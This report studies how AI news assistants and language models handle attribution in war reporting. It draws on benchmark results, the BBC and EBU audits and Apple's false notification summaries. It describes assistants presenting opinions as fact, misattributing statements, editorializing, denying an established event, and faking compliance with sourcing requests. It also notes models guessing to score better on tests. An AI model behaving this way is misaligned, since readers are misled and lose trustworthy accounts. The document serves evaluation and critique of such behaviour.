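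Whether a claim is worth checking is also independent of how confidently the speaker states it. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) labels both. In its example, "There are 700,000 pensioners in the State of Israel", the speaker is certain, but the claim is still worth checking. Wartime spokesmen make claims like this every day, and an assistant that treats confidence as a sign of truth will repeat them.

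NewsClaims, a dataset that Gangi Reddy and colleagues published in 2022, contains 889 claims from 143 news articles about COVID-19. Annotators recorded who made each claim and whether that person affirmed or refuted it. If the Talmera rebels denied the army's claim that there was a command post under the market, the two sides would be taking opposite stances on the same claim. A program that stored only the claim would treat their statements as the same.

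Two other datasets define stance in ways that are easy to confuse. For SemEval-2016, an international competition in language processing, annotators labelled whether each of 4,870 tweets favoured a target, such as Hillary Clinton or the legalisation of abortion, opposed it or did neither. RumourEval, first held in 2017, classified replies to rumours about news events, such as the 2014 Sydney siege, as supporting the rumour, denying it, asking about it or merely commenting. A reply such as "Who says so?" asks about the rumour without showing whose side the writer is on.

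In war reporting, support for a side needs to be kept separate from belief in its claims. A person can support Ukraine and doubt a particular Ukrainian claim about a missile, and a newspaper can quote an army at length without favouring it. A program that infers political sympathy from the mere presence of a source treats a basic practice of good reporting as evidence of bias.

### What language models can do

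In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) tested seven language models on FactBank without training them for it. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, out of 100. The highest score was 78.9 (OpenAI's o1) on the commitments of a text's author and 25.3 (DeepSeek's R1) on those of everyone else in the text.

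The figure of 25.3 exaggerates how badly R1 understood who said what. An answer counted only if the event, the source and the label all matched FactBank, which has intricate rules about what counts as an event. Of the 326 R1 errors that Murzaku and Rambow categorized, 150 concerned events that the model had missed or added.

The other errors bear more directly on summaries. In 123 cases the model chose the wrong source, often naming the author instead of the person quoted, which is the mistake that causes flattening. In another 53 it chose the wrong label, notably "true" or "probable" for an event nobody had said would happen. In their example, "Mary offered to buy an apple", Mary has not bought anything yet. A model with the same weakness could report that a corridor is open when an army has only offered to open one. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do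 considerably better.

A second line of research tests whether models can keep a person's belief separate from the facts. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even if X is absurd.

The final version of *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in November 2025 and covers 24 models. When a user's stated belief was false instead of true, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 64.4 per cent, and R1's fell from over 90 to 14.4 per cent. The models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging that the user held the belief.

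Results on other people's beliefs, as in "Mary believes that X", are more relevant to news than results on first-person beliefs. GPT-4o and later models were right about 95 per cent of the time on false third-person beliefs, against 62.6 per cent on false first-person beliefs. Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that these models' accuracy dropped by only 1.6 per cent when a third person's belief was false. "The army said" is much more like "Mary believes" than "I believe", so headlines about models failing to tell belief from fact overstate the problem for news summaries.

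The KaBLE result shows that models can usually represent a plain attribution when asked about it directly. But the test sentences are simple and known to be true or false, whereas a paragraph of war reporting often contains several claims whose truth is not yet known.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, asked why models fail in the first-person case. They gave 10 open-weight models the same 1,000 statements, half of them false, in 18 wordings, including "I was told" and "I read online". At one extreme, "I vaguely remember", models were 50 points more accurate on true statements than on false ones. At the other, "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on the false ones.

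In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 42.9 per cent consisted mainly of checking whether the statement was true. On false statements, answers with this kind of reasoning were right 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for the rest. The checking may not have caused the errors, since some prompts may lead to both, so the researchers changed the instructions and compared the results for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

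| Instruction | Accuracy on false statements |
|---|---|
| None about fact-checking | 48.3% |
| Must fact-check | 37.2% |
| May fact-check | 56.8% |
| Must not fact-check | 80.7% |

The models were already able to do the task, but they judged whether the statement was true instead of whether the speaker had claimed to believe it. A change inside the models that reduced their attention to the statement while answering worked less well as a fix. It raised accuracy on false statements from 59 to 71 per cent in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, but had small, mixed or no effects in the others.

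Nguyen and Salim warn that their instruction could also suppress legitimate corrections, and an assistant that summarizes a war should still check facts. It would make more sense to ask the assistant to state what a ministry said and then, separately, what others have established about it. The study's numbers may not hold for the leading commercial models, which it did not include, or for longer conversations.

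### Measuring how the press frames a war

Researchers have also applied these tools to war coverage. In *Identifying attributions of causality in political text*, García-Corral (2025) looked for statements that one thing caused another in 4,993 headlines about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, on the theory that much of framing consists of saying who caused what. Al Jazeera, the BBC and CNN published the headlines between May 2023 and February 2024.

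Eight research assistants labelled 1,238 of the headlines, with three labels for each. They called a headline causal only if it stated both a cause and an effect, and they marked the words that expressed each. García-Corral then trained two BERT models on part of this set. On held-out headlines, one averaged an F1 of 0.81 (out of 1) at recognising causal headlines, and the other averaged 0.93 at marking causes and effects. The held-out set had only 185 headlines, so these scores are approximate.

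All three outlets named Russia and Israel more often in causes than in effects. Al Jazeera and CNN named Hamas significantly more often as a cause, and only Al Jazeera named Palestine significantly more often as an effect. In headlines with the word "attack", CNN tended to present Hamas as the attacker, while Al Jazeera tended to present Israel as the attacker.

A country that launches an invasion ought to appear as a cause in headlines about that invasion, so these results are not a ranking of bias. The analysis also pools data from ten months, though the war in Gaza began in the middle of that period, and it does not adjust for which events each outlet covered. A difference between CNN and Al Jazeera could come from wording, the choice of events, or both.

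The method also does not record the source of a causal claim. It would extract the same cause and effect from "Israeli strike kills hundreds in hospital, Palestinian officials say" as from the headline without its last three words. García-Corral says explicitly that the programs identify causes that a text states, whether or not they are true. In the al-Ahli case, the reader also needs to know who stated the cause.

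*Beyond the Battlefield* (Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses a framework from Johan Galtung, a founder of peace research. Galtung contrasted war journalism, which focuses on violence, leaders and "us versus them", with peace journalism, which focuses on ordinary people, causes and solutions. Kaur and Arora collected about 22,000 English-language articles on the Israel-Palestine war from October 2023 to February 2024: 9,500 from the US, 8,000 from the UK and 4,000 from the Middle East. They excluded Israeli and Palestinian outlets to see how outsiders covered the war.

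Cohere's language model Command-R checked 9,000 of the articles for signs of each kind of journalism. It found more signs of war journalism in all three regions. In US passages about leaders, "president" appeared 861 times, while "civilian", the most common word in passages about ordinary people, appeared 24 times. A separate program that identifies who does what to whom found that US and British outlets more often presented Hamas as the assailant in attacks, while Middle Eastern outlets more often presented Israel as the assailant.

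Kaur and Arora labelled broad topics such as "security" or "morality" with a model whose average F1 on an existing human-labelled corpus was only 0.45. They read some of Command-R's output and judged it faithful to the articles, but they give no score for it. Command-R returned each passage with its target and a reason but not its speaker, so an article that quotes a politician's dehumanising remark to criticise it could count as using such language.

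A deeper problem with using the framework as a standard for summaries is that it counts attention to deaths, casualties and destruction as war journalism. By that measure, "A missile hit a market in Talmera" leans towards war journalism, although two reporters saw it happen and the sentence has no slanted words. Galtung openly wanted journalists to favour peace journalism. An assistant that adopted that preference would have to play down established violence, which would distort the record just as the word "punished" does.

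### Three models, three verdicts

Some researchers skip the component tasks and ask a model directly whether an article is biased. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with 22,066 BBC and Guardian articles from 2020 to 2024 on the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the countries involved. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of BERT trained to detect political bias. They asked Gemini and DeepSeek to choose "Left", "Right" or "Centre" and deliberately left the terms undefined.

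These are the results for coverage of Israel and Gaza after the war began:

| Outlet | Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | BERT | 11.6% | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| BBC | DeepSeek | 49.0% | 34.5% | 16.5% |
| BBC | Gemini | 11.5% | 83.9% | 4.5% |
| Guardian | BERT | 33.3% | 21.2% | 45.5% |
| Guardian | DeepSeek | 68.6% | 20.0% | 11.4% |
| Guardian | Gemini | 32.9% | 62.2% | 4.9% |

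According to BERT, the BBC's most common leaning was right. DeepSeek classified it as mostly left, and Gemini detected almost no leaning. The models' results also differed on the direction of change. After the war began, the Guardian's share of right-leaning articles rose from 32.0 to 45.5 per cent according to BERT, while its left-leaning share rose from 58.5 to 68.6 per cent according to DeepSeek.

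Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that these labels depend on the model and that they had no human labels for comparison. They suggest that a true label may not exist, which is a fair point about politics in general but also a reason not to ask whether these articles are left or right. Those terms don't correspond to the sides in either war, and some of the articles have nothing to do with a side. For example, both BERT and DeepSeek labelled a photograph of a Russian Sami person smoking fish as left-leaning.

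Chandra and colleagues also confuse attribution with sympathy. The most frequent three-word phrase in the BBC's Israel-Hamas coverage was "hamas-run health ministry", with 1,053 occurrences. They take it to suggest "a tendency of news reporting from Hamas's perspective", though critics of the phrase usually complain of the opposite bias. The BBC used it to identify the source of the figures. An assistant trained on a bias score that penalizes outlets for naming their sources would learn to leave out attribution.

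Narrower questions are more promising. Two annotators can agree on whether "the ministry said" applies to a death toll and point to the words that support their answer. If they disagree about "punished", they can at least argue over whether the article gives evidence of a motive. There is no comparable evidence to discuss in the disagreements among BERT, DeepSeek and Gemini.

### From a correct label to a good summary

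A program that labels an article perfectly may still summarize it badly. In Nguyen and Salim's experiment, models that could report a belief did something else until instructed not to. The experiment used questions about beliefs, not summaries, but the same thing could easily happen when a user asks for a one-sentence summary and the model drops "the army said" as padding.

Labels also don't determine what a report should include. The Talmera headline that gave only the army's account would pass a check of its labels, because its source, cue and content are all correct. And a model that can flag "punished" as slanted may still use it instead of "shelled" in its own writing.

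Counting attributions is an especially poor way to grade summaries because it rewards over-hedging. A better check is to apply FactBank's labels to both the newspaper's report and the summary, then compare them. The newspaper presents the missile as certain but does not commit to the toll. A summary has over-hedged if it leaves the missile uncommitted, and it has flattened the report if it presents the toll as certain.

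Even a perfect match would show only that a summary is faithful to its source. In FactBank, "certain" means that the author presents the event as certain, so a summary of the first UN News report on Kostiantynivka could match the report exactly and still blame Russia without qualification.

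## The BBC and EBU audits of news answers

In late 2024 the New York Times sent an alert about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister. On some iPhones, Apple's software shortened it to "Netanyahu arrested", although Netanyahu had not been arrested (Willison, 2024). Broadcasters have since published two audits of how AI assistants answer questions about the news, covering more than 3,000 answers in total.

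### Apple's notification summaries

The Netanyahu summary came from a feature of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI tools. According to heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence*, the feature shows a short overview when several messages from one app collect on a phone's lock screen. Willison understood that a small language model running on the phone wrote these overviews.

A warrant orders an arrest that may never happen. DeepSeek's R1 made similar mistakes on FactBank.

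In December 2024, Apple's news summary feature condensed a BBC alert about Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American health insurance executive, to "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". This was false, and the BBC had not reported it. The BBC confirmed that it had complained to Apple, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024). SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* lists further errors, including a Washington Post alert summarized as "Pete Hegseth fired". SAN also notes that the Mangione summary carried the BBC's logo, so a reader would have taken the false claim as the BBC's own statement.

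On 16 January 2025 Apple announced that it was disabling the summaries for news, The New York Times reported in *Apple Plans to Disable A.I. Features Summarizing News Notifications* (2025). The suspension was worldwide and also covered entertainment apps, according to Hersey's *Apple suspends generative AI news summaries worldwide amid media pressure* (2025).

Apple brought the news summaries back later that year in a test version of iOS 26, its next phone software. Users now had to choose news as a separate category. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* notes that it was the only category with a warning, in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." The software puts summaries in italics and marks them with a symbol, according to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications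 on your iPhone*. Users can also report a bad summary to Apple. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* described more strange results during testing, but 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* confirms that the feature stayed in the finished version.

The italics are an improvement because they show readers that the words are not the newspaper's. The red warning is less useful because it never changes, so it doesn't help readers tell "Netanyahu arrested" from an accurate summary. They have to open the original alert to find out, and most people read a summary to avoid doing that.

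### The BBC's first test

In the same month as its complaint to Apple, the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an assistant built around web search. It asked them to use BBC News as a source where possible. Its journalists found significant issues in 51 per cent of the answers, according to *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025). About nine answers in ten had at least some issue.

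Eight of 62 quotations from BBC articles were altered or missing from the cited page. Owen (2025), writing for Nieman Lab, reports that in December 2024 ChatGPT described Ismail Haniyeh as part of Hamas's leadership, five months after his assassination in Iran.

One answer made the opposite error of hedging too much. Asked about Lucy Letby, a British nurse, Gemini wrote that it was "up to each individual to decide" whether she was innocent or guilty. It didn't mention that courts had convicted her of murder and attempted murder. Those convictions are a matter of record, so a better answer would have stated them plainly and then, if anyone disputed them, said who and why.

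The journalists also found editorializing, most often in the short conclusions that assistants often add. Copilot ended an answer about Keir Starmer's promises by crediting the prime minister with a "comprehensive plan" for the country's pressing issues. Three of the four sources it cited were BBC articles, so readers could have attributed the praise to the BBC.

### How the October 2025 audit worked

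The BBC joined with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service media, to find out whether the problem went beyond one broadcaster. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the same four assistants in 14 languages.

All participants used the same 30 core questions, taken from real audience searches. The organisers chose the questions that the most broadcasters had covered, regardless of difficulty. None was meant as a trap, unlike the questions in tests that plant a false wartime claim. Each prompt first asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own journalism, for instance "Use NPR sources where possible. Why did the US bomb Yemen?"

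Staff entered each prompt in a new conversation, using the assistant's free version, between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Broadcasters that normally block assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. The Finnish broadcaster Yle took part in both Finnish and Swedish, which brought the total to 23 sets of 120 answers, or 2,760. Journalists rated 2,709 of them. The rest were refusals, failed attempts or answers that nobody was available to rate. Some broadcasters added their own questions, which produced another 353 answers. The EBU takes some examples from these but leaves them out of its main percentages.

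The 271 journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer. They rated it on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims
- whether the answer makes clear what is opinion and what is fact
- editorialization in passages that rely on the broadcaster's own content
- context, meaning whether a non-expert has enough information and enough viewpoints to understand the answer

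For each criterion, the reviewers chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and minor otherwise. Times editors applied a similar test to their al-Ahli headline when they asked what readers had come to believe.

Journalists had to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant produced it, so an assistant was not marked down if a death toll rose the following week. This is the right rule for war news, where whether a claim has been verified can change overnight.

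Project teams at each broadcaster then checked that every significant issue had clear evidence and was in the right category. This kind of check removes false alarms but does little to find problems the first journalist missed.

### The results

Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of answers, and at least a minor one in 81 per cent.

| Significant issue | All answers | Range between assistants | Range between broadcasters |
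|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 30–76% | 26–67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 15–72% | 14–51% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 18–22% | 8–40% |
| Context | 14% | 10–23% | 4–24% |
| Opinion and fact | 6% | 6–8% | 1–17% |
| Editorialization | 6% | 3–11% | 2–15% |

Gemini had a significant issue in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 37 per cent for Copilot, 36 for ChatGPT and 30 for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34 per cent. Most of Gemini's problems were with sourcing, and 42 per cent of its answers did not link to any specific page.

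The EBU announced the results in a press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), whose full headline puts the misrepresentation at "45% of the time". That overstates the finding, because the 45 per cent includes answers whose only fault was a missing or irrelevant link, and an answer without links can still represent the news correctly. The report's figure for answers that cited a participating broadcaster and misrepresented its content, through a significant inaccuracy or a faulty quotation, is much closer to what the headline describes, at 15 per cent of answers citing one. The press release explains the 45 per cent correctly further down, but many people will have seen only the headline.

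The 6 per cent figure for opinion and fact is the closest measure of flattening, although some flattened claims were probably counted under accuracy or context. It also understates the problem because it leaves out the minor issues of this kind that the EBU counted in another 17 per cent of answers. In total, journalists found some fault with the separation of opinion and fact in nearly a quarter of all answers.

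The editorialization figure covers only the 2,221 answers that referred to the participating broadcaster's content, because the broadcasters wanted to know about judgements that readers might attribute to them. It could therefore leave out an answer in which the assistant added "in an apparent war crime" to a passage citing only another outlet.

Copilot wrote the shortest answers and had the most trouble with context, at 23 per cent. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought the two were connected, which is plausible because a short answer has less room for a second viewpoint. But Copilot did no worse than the others at separating opinion from fact, so a short answer can still keep that distinction.

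### Questions about wars

"Why did the US bomb Yemen?" was among the worst-handled questions, with journalists finding significant issues other than sourcing in 46 per cent of the answers. Only "Is Trump starting a trade war?" (48 per cent) and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" (47 per cent) did worse, and these differences mean little with at most 92 answers per question. The gap between the Yemen question and the easiest ones, such as how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup (9 per cent), is far too large to be chance.

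The EBU's explanation is that assistants struggle with complicated timelines involving several actors. The United States had bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, in 2024 and again from March to May 2025, so an assistant could easily mix articles about two campaigns that took place under different presidents.

The question also asks for a reason, and governments give reasons for their own wars. "The US bombed Yemen to protect shipping" presents Washington's explanation as fact, while "The US said it bombed Yemen to protect shipping" attributes it. The EBU does not reproduce any of the Yemen answers, so nobody outside the project can tell how many failed in this way. Questions about motives are not always hard. Only 16 per cent of answers to "Why does Trump want to buy Greenland?" had significant issues, and the figure was the same for "Why does Zelensky not wear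 suits?", which concerns the president of a country at war.

The audit contains a clear example of an assistant presenting a government's reason as fact, though it concerns trade. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster Radio-Canada that the United States was "imposing tariffs equivalent to those applied by its trading partners". The journalist who rated the answer pointed out that this was the White House's claim, which several economists had refuted. An assistant that presented a government's reason for air strikes as fact would be making the same error.

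When SVT asked "Why can't Ukraine join NATO?", Perplexity's answer included the claims that Ukraine cannot join during a war and that possible membership was a reason for Russia's invasion. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the ways answers fail, Perplexity did not make clear that these were the positions of opposing sides. Without an attribution such as "Russia says", the second claim presents a justification for the invasion in the assistant's own voice.

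The Myanmar answers are relevant to conflict news because death tolls are just as contested in wars. Soon after the earthquake, the US Geological Survey's forecasting model gave a 35 per cent probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Perplexity gave the Italian broadcaster Rai this range and added that the figures "have not been officially confirmed". The hedge sounds careful, but it wrongly presents a computer forecast as a count that officials have yet to confirm. Assistants need to state what is uncertain and why, because a hedge that leaves this out can mislead readers as badly as no hedge at all.

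### Opinions that lost or changed their owner

Copilot told Czech Radio that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, so Copilot had flattened his opinion into fact.

An answer needs "Vondra said" in the sentence itself, because a link to Czech Radio doesn't show that a politician is speaking. If anything, the link suggests that the broadcaster vouches for the statement. A program that checks whether the cited page supports the sentence could find nothing wrong, since the words really were in the interview. Developers who measure attribution by counting citations will also miss the omission.

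Gemini made the reverse mistake with SVT. Asked whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator, it wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources," argued that his reforms had undermined democratic institutions. SVT had only reported such criticism. Its journalist called the answer "deeply troubling" because it presented a broadcaster with a duty of impartiality as a participant in the argument.

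Several other answers attributed statements to the wrong source. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of wildfire risk by Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. ChatGPT attributed a description of the Ukraine minerals deal as "balanced and fair" to President Volodymyr Zelensky, but it came from Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister. The wording was accurate, both officials belonged to the same government, and the article ChatGPT cited named Svyrydenko as the speaker. But in a war, a president's statement can commit a country to something that a minister's cannot.

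Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to" the site, he had not. An assistant that made the same mistake about a war would treat an outlet's lack of coverage of a massacre as a denial that it happened.

### The toolkit's failure types

The toolkit sorts failures into 38 types, with real answers as examples. Seven of these types matter most for separating reported fact from interpretation.

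| Failure type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to signpost opinion | Someone's view appears as fact | Copilot on NATO, from the Vondra interview |
| Incorrect attribution of opinion | A view goes to the wrong person or outlet | Gemini on SVT and Orbán |
| Omitted viewpoint | A position is missing, or readers can't tell whose it is | Perplexity on Ukraine and NATO |
| Editorialization | The assistant adds its own judgement | ChatGPT calling Trump's tariff methods "simplistic, even flawed" and citing Belgium's RTBF, which used neither word |
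| Partisan sources | An interested party supports a factual claim without disclosure | Gemini using two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy page on Putin's presidency |
| Unverifiable sourcing claim | The answer names an outlet but links to none of its pages | Gemini writing "according to CBC News" above five links to other sites |
| Over-confident tone | The answer sounds more certain than the evidence allows | ChatGPT calling Marine Le Pen's situation "a turning point in French politics" |

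In its entry on partisan sources, the EBU accepts the Kremlin's website as a proper source for the Russian government's official view. In war reporting, an army's statement is often the only source for what the army says it did, so an assistant that avoided such pages could not report the claim. The assistant fails when it uses such a page without telling readers whose it is.

The same applies to vague descriptions of speakers. In the BBC audit, Perplexity quoted "a commentator" on Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that the person was a cousin of the US vice-president, JD Vance. Perplexity also omitted news agencies, writing "according to RTBF" about articles that the broadcaster had taken almost entirely from agencies such as AFP. A reader who sees the same agency claim in three outlets may count three sources when there is only one.

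The toolkit lists over-confidence as a failure but has no entry for unwarranted doubt. Its description of a good answer asks for the appropriate level of uncertainty, and its entry on omitted viewpoints mentions false balance, which covers some cases. But the audit found worse cases. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini's answer called this "a misconception" and suggested that science fiction films might have confused the user. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

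The toolkit lists that answer under inappropriate tone, which understates the problem, because Gemini denied an established event. If developers trained an assistant only against these 38 failures, it could avoid most of them by attaching "reportedly" to every sentence. Adding an entry for casting doubt on confirmed facts, with the astronauts and the Letby answer as examples, would prevent this.

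### Weaknesses in the design

The request to use a particular broadcaster's sources let the broadcasters see what assistants did with their journalism, but it probably also produced some of the errors. In 54 per cent of Gemini's answers, journalists found phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with a link to a different outlet or no link. No other assistant did this in more than 4 per cent of its answers. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been complying with the request in words only. People who ask about the news seldom name the outlet they want credited, so Gemini's 72 per cent rate of sourcing problems may not reflect how often they see such problems.

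The request also indicated the user's likely location. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Trump's trade war mainly targeted Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that it mainly targeted the European Union. These answers came from different assistants, so the comparison can't separate the effect of location from the effect of the product, although the EBU presents it as a case of different facts for different users.

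The judges also had an interest in the result. Public broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, and the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to act against the companies that make them. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* quotes the director general of Germany's international broadcaster as saying that tech companies earn billions with publishers' content. But SVT's journalists are best placed to know what SVT reported, and the EBU published enough examples for outsiders to judge many of the complaints. Most of those examples support the complaints. The percentages are harder to check, because they depend on how 271 people distinguished "some" from "significant".

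Significant problems with opinion and fact ranged from 1 per cent of answers at one broadcaster to 17 per cent at another, which shows how much that line may have moved. Each rated about 120 answers to the core questions. If the true rate were about 6.5 per cent everywhere, a sample of that size would usually contain between 3 and 13 problem answers. These two broadcasters found about 1 and 20, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The four assistants differ so little on this criterion that chance could explain all of the variation between them. The results therefore depended more on who judged the answers, or in what language, than on which assistant wrote them.

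Assistants may be worse in some languages, but it is just as likely that the judges applied different standards. The EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare languages. The report gives no measure of agreement between judges like those for FactBank and PolNeAR. ARD, ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF all worked in German, so they could produce one with little effort by rating a few dozen of each other's answers without translation.

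The 45 per cent figure also lacks a human comparison. The EBU acknowledges that journalists make the same kinds of errors, and a panel using this form might well have found a significant issue in the Times's first al-Ahli headline. Mixing in unlabelled summaries written by journalists would have shown how much of the 45 per cent was due to the assistants and how much to strict marking.

Each answer received one rating per criterion, however many claims it contained. An answer that dropped the attribution from one claim out of ten could get the same rating as one that dropped it from all ten. The audit therefore measures how often readers encounter answers with a problem, but not how often an assistant drops an attribution. Measuring that requires texts in which the researchers know every claim and its source beforehand.

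### Did the assistants improve?

Only the BBC took part in both rounds. For the BBC, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 per cent of 362 answers in the first round to 37 per cent of 237 in the second, a drop too large to be explained by sampling chance.

| Significant issue, BBC answers only | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
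| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% |

The separation of opinion and fact improved most in proportion. Accuracy improved for Gemini and Copilot but not for ChatGPT or Perplexity.

Two changes in method bias the comparison between rounds in opposite directions. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which may have hidden some of the progress. But the second round's organisers had to settle the questions further in advance, so fewer concerned developing stories, which assistants handle worst. A question about al-Ahli on the night of the explosion would have been a much harder test than one about Yemen weeks after the bombing stopped.

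Refusals also fell, from 3 per cent of the BBC's questions in the first round to 0.5 per cent of all questions in the second. Fewer refusals are welcome when the answer is known, but an assistant should say when it isn't. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini offered explanation where a good reporter would set out the limits of what anybody knew.

The report includes no replies from the four companies, but it cites OpenAI research on why models guess. Developers' tests usually give a model credit for a correct answer and none for admitting uncertainty, so guessing raises its score. The researchers proposed scoring that does not penalize a model for honestly answering "I don't know". For conflict news, that scoring would need a safeguard, because a model could otherwise score well by claiming uncertainty about events that investigators have already confirmed.

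Readers would struggle to catch these errors. Journalists said checking a single answer could take several hours. Separate BBC research found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

The audit's figures describe products from the middle of 2025. ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the default before the report came out that October. Companies have released several generations of models since. The failure types remain useful for testing new assistants, but the 45 per cent figure is too old to serve as a current error rate.

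When the EBU published the results, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The October 2025 figures were still the ones being cited in July 2026, for example in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event at a United Nations meeting on AI in Geneva. By then, 10 per cent of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news, up from 7 per cent the year before.

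## Chatbots asked about the Iran war and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, missiles hit a compound in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school with children inside. People were soon asking chatbots whether the pictures were real. The EBU audit included few questions about developing stories, so it provides little evidence of how assistants answer while the facts are changing.

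The reported facts about the Minab strike kept changing for months. The official toll rose from 5 to 168, several early reports named the wrong attacker, and a claim that would have been reckless to make in February was well established by July.

### The first day

The first death toll came from IRNA, Iran's state news agency. The Associated Press' *5 students killed at a girls' school in southern Iran* (2026) added "in Israel-US strike, Iran's state-run IRNA news agency says". As with the al-Ahli headlines, a reader could easily attribute only the number to IRNA, and not the claim that Israel and the US carried out the strike.

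Hengaw's *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026), from a human rights group, lists official death tolls that rose on the day of the strike from 24 to 40, 53, 65, 85 and, by evening, 108. By the next day, Minab's prosecutor had announced 148. A rising toll isn't suspicious in itself while rescuers are still digging, though Hengaw calls the official statements conflicting. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) cites a Minab resident who said doctors at the local hospital had estimated at least 108 bodies by the end of the first day and thought the true number was higher.

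The reports were worse on who carried out the strike. Prothom Alo's *Iran*, an AFP story, quotes the county governor blaming an "Israeli missile attack" for 51 deaths. The Wire (2026) reproduced an Al Jazeera post that began with "An Israeli strike" and credited IRNA at the end. Dawn's *57 students dead, dozens wounded in Israeli strike on Iranian school* (2026) credits the governor in its headline, but the article cites IRNA for the toll and the governor only for the number of students under the rubble. Later evidence pointed to US forces. An assistant that attributed the toll to IRNA but wrote "an Israeli strike" in its own voice would have stated the error as fact.

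Many reports called the Minab school a girls' school, but boys and girls both attended, in separate rooms, according to the Associated Press reconstruction. Nobody seems to have disputed the phrase at the time, so an assistant looking for contested claims would not have flagged it.

### Locating the school and identifying the attacker

Journalists soon confirmed that the school in the pictures was in Minab. *AI on the frontlines* describes how members of the EBU's verification network compared satellite images with eyewitness videos and with Farsi signs on two nearby Iranian Revolutionary Guard buildings. This established where the damage was, but not how many people had died or who had fired.

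The EBU article left the second question open, but it stated that the attack "killed at least 168 people" without giving a source, a fault for which the EBU had marked down assistants. The figure came from Iranian state media, and Human Rights Watch (2026) still could not verify it on 7 March.

Human Rights Watch analysed 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath, 4 from funerals, and satellite images covering 25 years. The school was intact at 10:23 a.m., and the first video of the attack appeared online at 11:47. Munitions had directly hit at least eight structures in the compound. The small, round entry holes and the hits on separate buildings indicated accurate, guided weapons. This was strong evidence against a story then circulating online that a misfired Iranian missile had hit the school. Most published investigations of the al-Ahli hospital explosion, however, pointed to a misfire.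 An assistant therefore can't infer the cause of one explosion from the cause of a similar-looking one.

Researchers had also gathered 82 names of people reported dead, 57 of them from a list issued by the local governor's office. That is less than half the official toll of 168, but it doesn't refute that figure. Iran's internet traffic had fallen by 98 per cent, and the researchers could not safely speak to witnesses or families. A faithful summary could say that Human Rights Watch "could not verify" the toll, but saying it "questioned" the toll would add a judgement it didn't make.

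The school stood within the outer wall of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but since 2016 it had had its own street entrance and an inner wall separating it from the rest of the compound. "A school inside a military compound" and "a school with its own entrance, walled off from a base" are both accurate, but they suggest different reasons why it was hit. A fair summary needs to mention both the base and the wall.

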